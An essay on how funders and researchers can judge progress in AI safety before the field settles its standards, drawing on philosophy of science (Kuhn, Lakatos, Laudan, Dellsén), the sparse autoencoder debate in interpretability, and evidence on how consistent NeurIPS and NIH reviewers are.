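# Judging research progress before a field matures: the case of AI safety

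## Why progress is hard to see in a young field

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its most discussed part, AI alignment, is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. From 2022, AI laboratories put staff onto an alignment agenda built around the sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a neural network's internal activity as a few active "features" that people might be able to understand. For a while, it looked like the answer to a problem that had held the field back for years. By 2025, attempts to put the features to practical use had given mixed results. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey, who had helped introduce the method, wrote of a crisis. Other researchers kept producing good work with it and felt less need to replace it.

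Funders and laboratories have to choose whom to support or hire before it is known who was right. The timing problem is the difficulty of telling who is advancing a field before its later results and standards show it. An early verdict on a contribution is one reached before its consequences are clear, and a later verdict is one reached after they are clear or the field has settled its standards.

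### How a field comes to agree on what counts

People who discuss this problem in AI safety tend to borrow their vocabulary from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in its original sense, is a concrete achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks* or Benjamin Franklin's work on electricity, that is impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and leaves them plenty of unsolved problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* lists three functions of such an achievement: it suggests new puzzles, suggests ways of tackling them, and sets the standard for judging proposed solutions. The last function matters most to someone who has to judge other people's research.

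Normal science is research that takes a paradigm as its foundation. Kuhn compares it to solving jigsaw puzzles, because the solver can assume that a solution exists and knows the rules it must obey. For example, someone who builds an instrument to measure the wavelengths of light must use accepted optical theory to show that the numbers it produces are wavelengths. If they can't, their colleagues may well conclude that they have measured nothing.

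A field that has no shared paradigm yet is preparadigmatic. Its researchers may be good scientists, but they belong to competing schools that disagree about which phenomena are important, and every author has to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Kuhn concludes that progress at this stage is easy to see inside a school and very hard to see anywhere else. Members count each success as an addition to their school's achievements, while everyone else is still asking whether the school's foundations are worth building on.

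Once a field matures, its textbooks mention only the past work that readers can take as a contribution to today's problems, which makes the field's history look like steady progress toward the present. Newton credited Galileo with finding that the constant force of gravity makes a body fall a distance that grows with the square of the time. Galileo's discussion of falling bodies rarely mentions forces, and Kuhn argues that his framework did not even permit the question Newton credited him with answering. John Dalton, the founder of chemical atomism, left three incompatible accounts of how he came to it. All three make him appear interested from early on in the problems of chemical proportions that he later became famous for solving, but those problems seem to have occurred to him only together with their solutions.

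*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) divides the history of AI safety into three eras, over which the field matures from pure speculation into a rigorous discipline. But the chapter also records that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, that the institute later gave up this goal and turned to the dangers of such AI, and that Yudkowsky now regards most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete. Still, a history that runs from speculation to rigour makes it easy to assume that a careful reader in 2005 could have told which speculations would contribute to that progress.

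Later verdicts rest on more evidence than early ones, but they are biased too. The winners of a scientific dispute train the next generation, and Kuhn points out that they are unlikely to describe their own victory as anything less than progress.

### Missing evidence, missing standards and deadlines

Sometimes progress is hard to see because the results are not in yet. For decades scientists tried and failed to derive the observed motion of the moon from Newton's laws. Some of them proposed changing the inverse-square law of gravity at small distances. In 1750 one of them worked out how to apply the existing laws successfully. Kuhn describes this as a puzzle with fixed rules. In 1740 nobody could know whether Newton's theory would pass the test, but the people working on it knew that passing meant calculating a motion that matched the observed one. Anyone unsure whom to believe only had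 to wait while the work went on.

Waiting helps much less when researchers have not agreed on what success would be. Experimenters in the eighteenth century measured electrical attraction with devices like the pan balance, and their results were neither consistent nor simple. Other researchers paid little attention. They had no theory for interpreting the figures because they could not agree on what electricity fundamentally was. Some treated attraction as basic and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Others treated the two as equally basic. Still others thought of electricity as a fluid running through conductors, and had trouble explaining many of the attractions and repulsions. An observer could not have judged which group was ahead by waiting for more measurements.

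Agreement formed around Franklin's explanation of the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, and this ended the stalemate. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb could later design an apparatus whose measurements his contemporaries knew how to interpret, and several of them had predicted the result. According to Kuhn, electricians added few new sorts of phenomena to their lists in the half-century after 1740. The big change was that they could take their foundations for granted. Evidence helped bring about this agreement, since the jar was a striking thing to explain. Time alone does not produce agreement. The study of light went from antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century without one generally accepted view of what light is.

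A further difficulty in AI safety is that decisions may have to be made before either the results or the agreement arrives. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier laboratories, expect this within one to four years, while the median forecast for a related milestone in a large survey of experts was 2047. They warn that this uncertainty may not resolve before consequential decisions are needed.

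Suppose a government must decide by a fixed date whether a laboratory may deploy a very capable system, and the case for the system's safety rests on a method nobody has tried on anything so capable. The government cannot wait for more evidence, and even if every alignment researcher agreed tomorrow on what would count as success, they would still lack the results when the date came. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes a related problem, though only as its author's intuition. It suggests that models have become better aligned by several measures as they have become more capable, but that the improvement is not keeping up with the rising stakes.

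Kuhn thought that mature sciences move quickly partly because their members can choose problems that look solvable with the tools they have. Engineers and many doctors have to work on urgent problems, which may have no solution. Alignment researchers are mostly in the same position as engineers.

A single dispute can involve all of these problems, as the one over sparse autoencoders does, so it helps to ask which of them is causing the disagreement. More experiments will supply evidence on whether sparse autoencoders help with some practical task. But Sharkey also complains that the field has no satisfactory definition of a "feature". Until it has one, two competent people can study the same set of features and disagree about whether the tool has found the right ones, and a larger set will not settle the disagreement. Meanwhile, a laboratory may have to decide whether to rely on the tool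 when checking its next model.

### Why experts are hard to recognise too

The obvious way to judge progress is to ask an expert, but how well that works depends on what an expert is, and philosophers disagree about that. Michel Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, compares two accounts. On the first, which Alvin Goldman and David Coady have defended, experts are people who can help laypeople with questions they could not answer alone. Croce thinks this definition includes too many people and risks excluding some real experts. A grandmother who knows a little zoology can explain to her grandson how fish breathe without being an expert on fish. A chemist who makes discoveries but cannot explain them to anyone outside chemistry is still an expert.

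Croce therefore prefers a research-oriented account, on which an expert is someone who can contribute to the field's epistemic progress by answering its open questions. This takes a better understanding of the field than most people have, as well as traits such as curiosity, perseverance and creativity. Without these traits, a person can understand a subject very well and never advance it. Knowing many correct answers is not enough either. Croce imagines a ski instructor who memorises the answers to 10,000 physiology questions and gets his brother through a licensing examination. The instructor knows many truths about physiology but doesn't understand how they are connected, so he could not answer a new question.

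If experts are people who can advance a field's questions, then someone who cannot recognise an advance cannot use this definition to recognise an expert. Croce's chemist counts as an expert because she has made discoveries, and that test works because chemists broadly agree on what a discovery is. Where rival schools disagree about this, the test becomes circular for outsiders, who need experts to identify the advances that would show who the experts are.

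The definition is not completely circular in practice, because it concerns a capacity, which can also show itself in other ways, such as good work in a neighbouring field that has settled standards. Often, though, nobody knows how far success there carries over. Croce reports Goldman's argument that the difficulty of finding out who holds true beliefs in a domain does not show that nobody does. Similarly, AI safety may well have experts who are already advancing it but whom outsiders have no good way to identify.

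### Is AI safety preparadigmatic?

Many people in AI safety describe the field as pre-paradigmatic. One example is Dovetail, a research group that works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideally reliable reasoning agent would work. This agenda is associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On its page *Pre-paradigmatic*, Dovetail applies the term to agent foundations and to alignment generally, arguing that researchers have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, though they do agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems that need a paradigm.

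Recent papers support the first half of that description. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) collects definitions of alignment that refer variously to human values, designers' goals, and the norms of a particular community of users. A chatbot that fits one community's norms perfectly might conflict with everyone else's values, so researchers who hold different definitions would score the same work differently. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) addresses questions that the researcher Nora Ammann has been asking since 2023, including what counts as evidence in alignment research and how to measure progress. The paper proposes enforceable rules, such as publishing a study's plan before running it, which suggests that the field has not yet settled these questions.

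Some writers on alignment research forums think the comparison between AI safety and the fields Kuhn described is overrated. They say those fields aim at discovery, whereas AI safety aims to build a powerful AI that is good for humanity. In their view, AI safety researchers agree on this goal but are confused about how to reach it, so a large engineering project like the Apollo programme is a better model than early physics. They also complain that Kuhn's scheme has little support beyond his own case studies. Kuhn partly supports their argument, because he sets medicine, technology and law apart as fields that exist mainly to meet an outside need, and does not expect them to form around a single paradigm as the sciences do.

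The claim about agreed ends is the weak point. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment presumes a stable and identifiable set of human values or intentions, that the problem is unsolvable wherever someone does specify it, and that a solution for individual systems would not necessarily prevent the harms that arise when many people and machines interact. The second claim is very strong, but even a reader who rejects it can see that researchers are arguing in print over whether the goal makes sense. A shared goal also does not provide a measure of partial progress. Rocket engineers can fire an engine on a test stand, but alignment researchers have no agreed equivalent for testing whether a method will work in a system much more capable than today's.

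The argument is sharpest over mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that people often call it pre-paradigmatic. Sharkey replies that it never was, because it inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism (the study of thought using artificial neural networks). That paradigm includes many of its methods and the idea that networks represent things and spread those representations over many neurons. Neuroscientists burn, cool or stimulate parts of a brain to see what changes, and interpretability researchers switch off parts of a network for the same reason. Researchers in the two fields even value similar findings, such as a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in a human brain and a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network.

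Within this paradigm, Sharkey distinguishes two waves. In the first, from about 2012, researchers tried to show that networks contain structure that people can interpret, but they struggled with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The second began in 2022 with the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons, which made sparse autoencoders the natural tool. Unsolved problems have since accumulated in this second wave. For example, features split into smaller ones when researchers enlarge the set, and the theory does not explain why features are arranged geometrically as they are. Sharkey suggests that a different method, which Sharkey's own team works on, might resolve these problems, and so has a stake in this diagnosis.

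Readers of the post raised fair objections. One with a background in neuroscience pointed out that nearly every experimental science varies things to see what happens, so shared methods are weaker evidence of a shared paradigm. Another said that "pre-paradigmatic" now means that no remotely satisfactory paradigm exists for the parts that matter. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* makes a similar claim, with the example of an imaginary researcher who studies entropy without having the concept. The researcher sees the quantity rise when a system warms up and also when two gases mix, and concludes that it must be responding to several unrelated things.

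Sharkey concedes that the question is partly subjective, that the label may be valid if one sees the subject as a branch of machine learning, and that the answer may not change what anyone should do. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "paradigm" means. Critics complained early on that Kuhn used the word in many ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a broad sense, the whole set of commitments a community shares, from a narrow sense, an exemplary solved problem. Sharkey has a reasonable case in the broad sense. The case is weaker in the narrow sense because, by Sharkey's own account, computational neuroscience has not made a huge amount of progress, so it may have no exemplary solved problem for another field to inherit.

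The inherited standard helps a reader judge whether a particular paper has shown that some part of a network takes part in an interesting computation. It doesn't help them judge whether knowing this brings safe AI any closer, and interpretability researchers have no more of an agreed standard for that than the rest of the field.

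## Deciding what is being judged

A paper can establish that part of a neural network carries out a particular computation, and readers may still disagree about whether the work is progress, often because they are answering different questions. One reader is judging whether the researchers worked carefully and their data support their claims, another whether the project was a sensible use of a year, and a third whether the field is now closer to an answer it needs.

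It helps to ask separately whether the work was competent, whether it was worth pursuing, and whether it advanced the field. A capable reader can usually judge competence soon after the work appears. Whether it was worth pursuing depends on the evidence and alternatives that existed when the researchers chose it, which later events can't change. Whether it advanced the field may stay unclear for decades. The same project can do well on one question and badly on another, since researchers can test a hopeless idea carefully or run bad experiments on an excellent one.

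### What counts as an advance

Philosophers disagree about what scientific progress consists of. Finnur Dellsén's *Scientific Progress* compares the four main accounts, starting from the history of the atom. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. J.J. Thomson concluded that they contain electrons, spread evenly through a positively charged substance. Ernest Rutherford put most of the atom's mass in a small nucleus, and Niels Bohr then revised Rutherford's theory. Most people would call every step an improvement, but all four theories are strictly speaking false, so progress cannot simply mean discovering the truth.

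Perhaps each theory was closer to the truth than the one before. To make this precise, Ilkka Niiniluoto and Graham Oddie start from a list of all the ways the world could be, and measure how well a theory matches the way it actually is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Science progresses when a theory gives way to one with a higher score. Nobody can calculate this at the time, because they would already have to know which possibility is the actual one. They can only calculate a theory's expected truthlikeness, which is its average score across the possibilities, weighted by how probable each one is on the evidence:

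ExTr(T, E) = Σ Pr(Cᵢ | E) × Tr(T, Cᵢ)

Here T is the theory, E is the evidence, each Cᵢ is a possibility, and Tr is the score. Suppose the world is either X or Y. The old theory scores 0.6 in X and 0.4 in Y, and the new one scores 0.9 in X and 0.2 in Y. Someone who thinks X is 70% likely expects 0.54 from the old theory and 0.69 from the new one, and sees progress. Someone who thinks X is 30% likely expects 0.46 and 0.41, and sees a step backwards. They disagree about progress because they disagree about what the world is probably like, as rival schools in a young field do. David Miller has also objected that the scores depend on the language used to state the theories, so the same change can count as progress in one vocabulary and a step backwards in another. This is a difficulty for a field whose members still disagree about its basic concepts.

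Larry Laudan holds that science progresses when its theories solve more problems, or more important ones, and leave fewer unsolved. For example, Bohr's theory of the atom could explain why hydrogen emits light only at certain fixed wavelengths, which Rutherford's could not. Laudan also counts conceptual problems, such as a contradiction inside a theory or a clash between two theories that scientists want to keep. His definition leaves out truth, which he thought was out of reach. He saw it as a great advantage that people can check whether progress in his sense has happened.

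A drawback of Laudan's account is that the problems need not be real. Nicole d'Oresme, a medieval scholar, believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. If he had adopted a theory that explained how, Laudan would apparently have to count it as progress. The philosopher Alexander Bird thinks this is plainly wrong, whatever Oresme might have said. A field without a paradigm raises a further difficulty, because Laudan assesses solutions from within a research tradition, the set of background assumptions that determines what counts as a problem and how much it matters. A school could therefore report excellent progress by setting itself easy problems.

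Bird himself thinks science progresses when it accumulates knowledge, which requires beliefs that are both true and justified. His main example is the French physicist René Blondlot, who believed in a new kind of radiation called N-rays because of visual impressions he arguably had reason to distrust. Bird says Blondlot's "discovery" would not have been progress even if N-rays had turned out to exist. Contemporaries can examine a belief's justification immediately, but they may have to wait to learn whether it is true. Dellsén instead argues that people hesitate to call the Blondlot case progress because they disapprove of how he reached his belief. If so, the example is a good reason to judge competence separately from progress.

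Dellsén defends a fourth account, on which science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or reliably predict more of the world than they could before. They don't need a justification for the theory they use. Dellsén counts Albert Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, as progress even though it relied on a theory of heat that was still highly speculative. But if scientists established beyond doubt that births outside Berlin's hospitals rise with the number of storks around the city, they would know something new without understanding anything better, so on Dellsén's account even a competent study of this kind would not be progress.

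A judge doesn't have to choose one of these accounts, and Dellsén allows that the best one may combine several. But they differ in what someone judging at the time can observe. Judging by predictions avoids the worst of these difficulties, because rival schools can agree on whether an event happened even when they disagree about why. If researchers say they can predict when a trained model will misbehave, people who share none of their assumptions can test the claim. Theoretical work offers fewer tests of this kind.

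### Lakatos's test

Imre Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, builds a test for whole lines of research around prediction. Lakatos judges a research programme, a series of theories with some central claims in common, because almost any single theory has failed predictions to explain away. Applied to Newton's astronomy, the test goes like this:

1. Find the hard core, the claims that members of the programme refuse to give up. For Newtonians these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation.
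2. Find the auxiliary hypotheses. Newton's laws predict nothing about the night sky until someone adds the positions, masses and velocities of the planets.
3. When a prediction fails, see what the researchers change. They may keep the hard core and revise the auxiliary hypotheses, ideally by following a plan they already had. When a planet strayed from its expected path, Newtonians looked for another body pulling on it.
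4. Ask whether the revised theory predicts anything new that its predecessors and rivals did not.
5. Check whether some of these new predictions come true.

A programme that keeps passing the last two steps is progressive. A programme is degenerating if its members only explain facts after other people have found them, or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's standard example of a degenerating programme was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially developed society, and after it happened in Russia instead, they explained why.

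It isn't always obvious what counts as new. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* recounts, Lakatos later accepted Elie Zahar's proposal that a known fact can count as new if the programme's hard core wasn't devised to explain it. This seems right, but it means a judge has to find out what the researchers were trying to explain when they built the theory.

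Lakatos also applied the idea to work that makes no empirical predictions. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories. This raised smaller problems, which raised still smaller ones, and because Carnap solved some of them, the programme looked busy and successful to its members. It ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos didn't mind if researchers ended up solving a different problem that was at least as interesting as the original, but he objected if they solved only problems of their own making. Carnap was careful and precise, and was commonly thought to have won his argument with Karl Popper, so the work was competent even if Lakatos was right about the programme. Anyone judging mathematical work on alignment can likewise ask whether the solved sub-problems bear on the question that made people care.

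### How long to wait

The test is deliberately lenient. If the earth moves around the sun, as Copernicus proposed in 1543, the nearest stars should appear to shift over the year, but astronomers could not measure this shift until 1838. Lakatos concludes that a programme that is far behind can always make a comeback, and that one can be "wise" only after the event.

His friend Paul Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* that the test can tell people what to do only if it comes with a time limit, because what looks like decline may be the start of a long advance. Without a limit, he thought, the standards were a "verbal ornament". But people could ask of any limit why they shouldn't wait a little longer, and Lakatos had made much the same complaint about philosophers who wanted to drop a theory as soon as a prediction failed.

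Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do about it. Lakatos held that someone may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as they admit how badly it is doing, because "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk".

This is a good answer for a researcher deciding how to spend their own time, but it is much less helpful to a funder, and Lakatos did not stick to it. A few lines later he writes that journals should refuse papers from people who cling to a degenerating programme and that research foundations should refuse them money. That is advice, so it raises Feyerabend's question again. In a footnote, Lakatos concedes that such decisions take common sense and may be controversial.

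In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported very large differences between the scores of successive generations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme became the more progressive of the two. A foundation that had followed Lakatos's advice in 1974 would have stopped funding the wrong programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still calls Feyerabend's challenge an open problem.

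A funder does not need a theory of science to set a time limit, because they have a budget and often a deadline. When they end a grant after four years, they may only be judging that the money would do more good elsewhere, which is compatible with the agenda succeeding later.

### Accepting an idea and pursuing it

In 1977 Laudan drew a distinction that suits this situation better, between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means working on it. *Scientific Promise* (2026) traces the modern concept of pursuit-worthiness (whether an idea deserves further work now) back to this distinction. Laudan noticed that scientists often pursue theories that are "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief, than their rivals". A new theory has had less testing than an old one, so if scientists worked only on theories they had good reason to accept,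 they would never start on a new one.

*Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) explains why judging whether a theory is worth pursuing requires different criteria from judging whether to accept it, not just a lower bar. If the criteria were the same, the best-established theory would still rank first, and everyone would work on it. But a theory with serious problems can deserve work because it might solve something that no other theory can.

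Laudan's rule was to pursue the research tradition with the highest rate of progress. A tradition that solved a hundred problems long ago may be slower now than a newcomer that has solved six in two years. In *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, Von Eckardt (1990) criticised the rule, particularly with the dispute over cognitive science in mind. The rule is hard to apply to an agenda in its first year, which has no track record to calculate a rate from.

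Philosophers have since proposed other signs of promise, including an idea's capacity to generate new empirical work and its potential to become coherent. *Rationally warranted promise* (2025) treats the choice of what to pursue more like an economic decision, which depends on the research's possible gains, its costs, how one should allow for risk, and whose perspective one takes. The paper's examples include extensions of the best current theory of matter. None has convincing evidence in its favour so far, but many physicists still consider them worth pursuing.

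Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer argue in *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* that a pursuit is rational for someone if it serves a particular set of goals, which may be practical or purely intellectual. The same alignment agenda could be a good choice for a doctoral student who wants to learn a difficult method and a poor one for a foundation that wants a usable safety test within two years. The student and the foundation can therefore disagree about whether to pursue the agenda even if they agree on every fact about it.

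In *Sins of inquiry*, DiMarco and Khalifa start from the question of whether a pursuit is open to criticism. This suggests checking whether researchers have said why they chose their project over the alternatives. If they haven't, outsiders have little to criticise and little reason to trust that the project is promising.

### When a long shot fails

A funder might have to choose between two research agendas that cost the same. Agenda A has a 5% chance of producing a result worth 100 on the funder's own scale, and agenda B has a 60% chance of producing a result worth 5. On average, A is worth 5 and B is worth 3, so A is the better bet even though it has a 95% chance of failing.

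Suppose the funder chooses A and it fails. The probability of failure was 0.95 if the 5% estimate was right and 1.0 if A was hopeless from the start. Someone who began with even odds between those two possibilities should now put about 51% on "hopeless", so they have learned almost nothing about whether the choice was good. If the funder had chosen B and it had failed, the two probabilities would have been 0.40 and 1.0, and the same person should move from 50% to about 71%, because failure is much stronger evidence against a prediction of likely success than against a prediction of unlikely success.

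A longer record helps, but slowly. If a funder backs twenty independent agendas like A, there is a 36% chance that all of them fail even though every estimate was right. The evidence would favour "hopeless" by ten to one only after about 45 failures in a row. These odds also affect who should take such bets. The funder with twenty of them has a 64% chance of at least one large success, while a researcher who spends a career on one will probably have none.

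The argument is open to abuse, since anyone can describe a failed project as a reasonable long shot. A beats B only if its chance of success is above 3%. If the true figure was 2%, the funder should have chosen B, but a judge cannot detect the mistake from the outcome, because A is almost as likely to fail with a 5% chance of success as with a 2% chance (0.95 against 0.98). The judge has to examine the reasons for the estimate, including which steps had to succeed and whether anyone already had evidence that one of them would fail. Where the agenda failed also matters, because failure at a step its backers had considered nearly certain counts against their judgement far more than failure at the step they had always called doubtful.

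### Negative results and clearer questions

Sometimes a failure is an advance. A theory gets closer to the truth when scientists remove a false claim and keep the true ones, and on Bird's account a well-supported finding that a method doesn't work is knowledge. But it is hard to establish what failed. A prediction follows from a central idea together with many auxiliary hypotheses, as Lakatos's test assumes, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of them is wrong.

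When a method for detecting deception in an AI model fails in an experiment, the idea behind the method may be mistaken. But the researchers may also have trained the detector badly, or used a model too weak to deceive anyone in the relevant way. The result advances the field only if they have ruled out enough of these other explanations for other people to change what they do.

Clearer formulations are harder to judge, but Lakatos's early work on mathematics has a useful example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his imaginary classroom discussion of a conjecture about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The conjecture is that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2. For a cube this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Then a student proposes a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another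 student wants to scrap the conjecture, but the teacher prefers to find out which step of the proof fails. Working through such cases exposes unstated assumptions and gives the class a clearer idea of what a polyhedron is and what the conjecture depends on.

The same procedure can also leave a question with no content. The class could exclude every solid with a hollow or a tunnel, but this would also exclude some that obey the formula, such as a cube with a square tunnel through it (16 − 24 + 10 = 2). At the extreme, they would be claiming only that the formula holds for all the solids for which it holds. Alignment researchers who defined an aligned system as one that passes their test would be making a similar mistake, because their question would be clear but no longer the one anybody wanted to answer.

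Laudan counts it as progress when scientists recognise an unsolved problem as a pseudo-problem and drop it. That is reasonable only if they can show what was confused about the question, since otherwise a field could advance by declaring its hardest problems meaningless. A new formulation of a problem can reasonably be counted as an advance when its answer would still matter to the original problem and when it lets people test something, find a counterexample or abandon a line of work for a reason they can state.

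Anyone who asks for a verdict on a piece of research, or reads one, can use this table to check which question it answers.

| Question | What to examine | When the evidence is available | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the work competent? | The methods, data and proofs, and whether the conclusions go beyond them | Usually on publication, or once someone checks the work | Taking careful work for important work |
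| Was it worth pursuing? | The reasons, costs and alternatives at the time, and whose goals the work was to serve | When the researchers or funders make the choice | Judging the choice by its outcome |
| Did it advance the field? | What people can now predict, explain, solve or rule out, and whether it bears on the original problem | Sometimes within months, often only after years or decades | Taking a busy agenda for one that is getting somewhere |

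## Using other researchers' verdicts, and how often they hold up

Someone who cannot judge a piece of alignment research will usually ask people who work in the field. Researchers have tested these early verdicts by having separate groups of reviewers judge the same work, and by comparing reviewers' scores with what became of the work years later. Most of the evidence comes from machine learning and medicine, where people agree much more about what good work looks like than alignment researchers do, so early verdicts in AI safety are unlikely to be more reliable.

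### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two committees judge each one independently. The chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, looked back at this experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021, in which the reviewers did not know that a second committee had the same paper.

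| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement to expect if both had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, but that figure understates how often they disagreed about which papers to accept, because they rejected most papers and largely agreed on those. In 2014 they both rejected 101 papers, both accepted 22, and split on 43. Before the results came out, Cortes had guessed they would disagree on 25% of papers and Lawrence 20%. A paper that one committee accepted had about an even chance of being accepted by the other. The sample was small, and Cortes and Lawrence put the true chance anywhere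 from about 38% to a little over 60%, but the 2021 result was almost the same.

The committees agreed least, relative to chance, on which papers were best. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers to highlight at the conference and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. The committees disagreed 35% less often than they would have by chance about which papers to accept, but only 8% less often about which to highlight. This weakens the case for funders relying on reviewers to identify the few contributions that matter most.

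Many of the split decisions were close calls. Reviewers could mark a decision as one they were willing to change, and if those cases count as agreement, the disagreement in 2021 falls from 23% to 16%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed the people in charge of the split papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of the replies they called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right.

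More worryingly, other splits arose because one committee noticed a faulty proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other missed. Early verdicts should be most reliable on such questions of competence. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so a unanimous verdict doesn't guarantee that a second committee would agree.

To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into three parts:

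score = f + b + ε

Here f is the part of the score that all reviewers of the paper share, b is how generous a reviewer is in general, and ε is that reviewer's own opinion of the particular paper. The variances of f, b and ε were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Without the differences in generosity, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. Co-authors also disagree about their own work, and in a survey at the 2021 conference, people who had written several papers together disagreed about a third of the time on which was better.

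Cortes and Lawrence call the shared part of the score "objective", but it only measures what reviewers have in common. They point out that two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree with each other and still choose badly. They also see an advantage in inconsistent mistakes, because if every committee made the same mistake about a certain kind of paper, that kind would never get in.

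### Scores and later results

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared the reviewers' scores with the number of citations each paper had received. Among the 414 accepted papers the correlation was 0.05, which is close to zero. Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Nearly all accepted papers have high scores, and that narrow range may explain part of the difference. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

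Reviewers had also said whether a paper might have a major impact, and these answers did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best guide (0.25), whatever they thought of the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers and that clear papers also attract more citations.

Studies of grant reviews seem to conflict. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ranks applications by percentile, with 0 the best. In an analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008, a score about ten points worse went with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The analysis compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, and it adjusted for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions. The panels therefore seem to have learned something from the proposals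 that they could not have learned from a CV.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants that scored 20 or better because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, the scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more cited grant about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

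Both results can be true. In the group that Fang and colleagues studied, a score ten points worse was associated with about 96 fewer citations on average, but predictions based on the score were typically off by about 600 citations. A large agency that makes thousands of grants can benefit from a small average advantage, but someone choosing between two sound proposals learns very little from one scoring slightly higher.

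Both analyses also found that the very best scores from NIH panels had some predictive value, unlike the NeurIPS committees' choices of papers to highlight. Fang and colleagues found that grants scoring 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, although 17% of those with a perfect score of 0 produced no citations. Neither analysis can show how many excellent proposals the panels turned down, because both cover only grants that NIH funded.

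Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best fifth of applications and let NIH choose among them by lot or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for one of its grant programmes. A lottery is reasonable when reviewers can recognise unsound work but cannot rank the rest, though a funder with a clear view of what the field needs would not be using that knowledge.

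### What citations leave out

These studies treat citations as the later verdict, mostly because citations are easy to count. Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations don't measure whether companies adopt an idea or whether it influences public policy or improves public understanding. A paper can also collect citations because many people want to refute it or because it provides a convenient dataset.

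Citation counts miss much of the influence of AI safety research. A careful negative result that persuades ten laboratories to abandon a method may get few citations, because people rarely write papers about projects they decided not to start. A safety technique that a company uses without publishing anything about it may get none.

Citations are also just researchers' opinions, recorded later. When competing schools disagree about which questions matter, the largest school will produce the most citations and give most of them to its own members. The weak correlation at NeurIPS shows that reviewers and later authors valued different papers, but not which group was right.

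### Late recognition

Some research takes years to gain readers. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 papers from 2001 over fifteen years. They counted a paper as novel if its references paired journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant subjects. For example, one paper connected research on valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, with research on an enzyme that suppresses gene activity. Only 9 of its 861 journal pairs were new, but that put it among the most novel 1% of papers in its subject. The paper prompted many studies of the drug as a possible cancer treatment.

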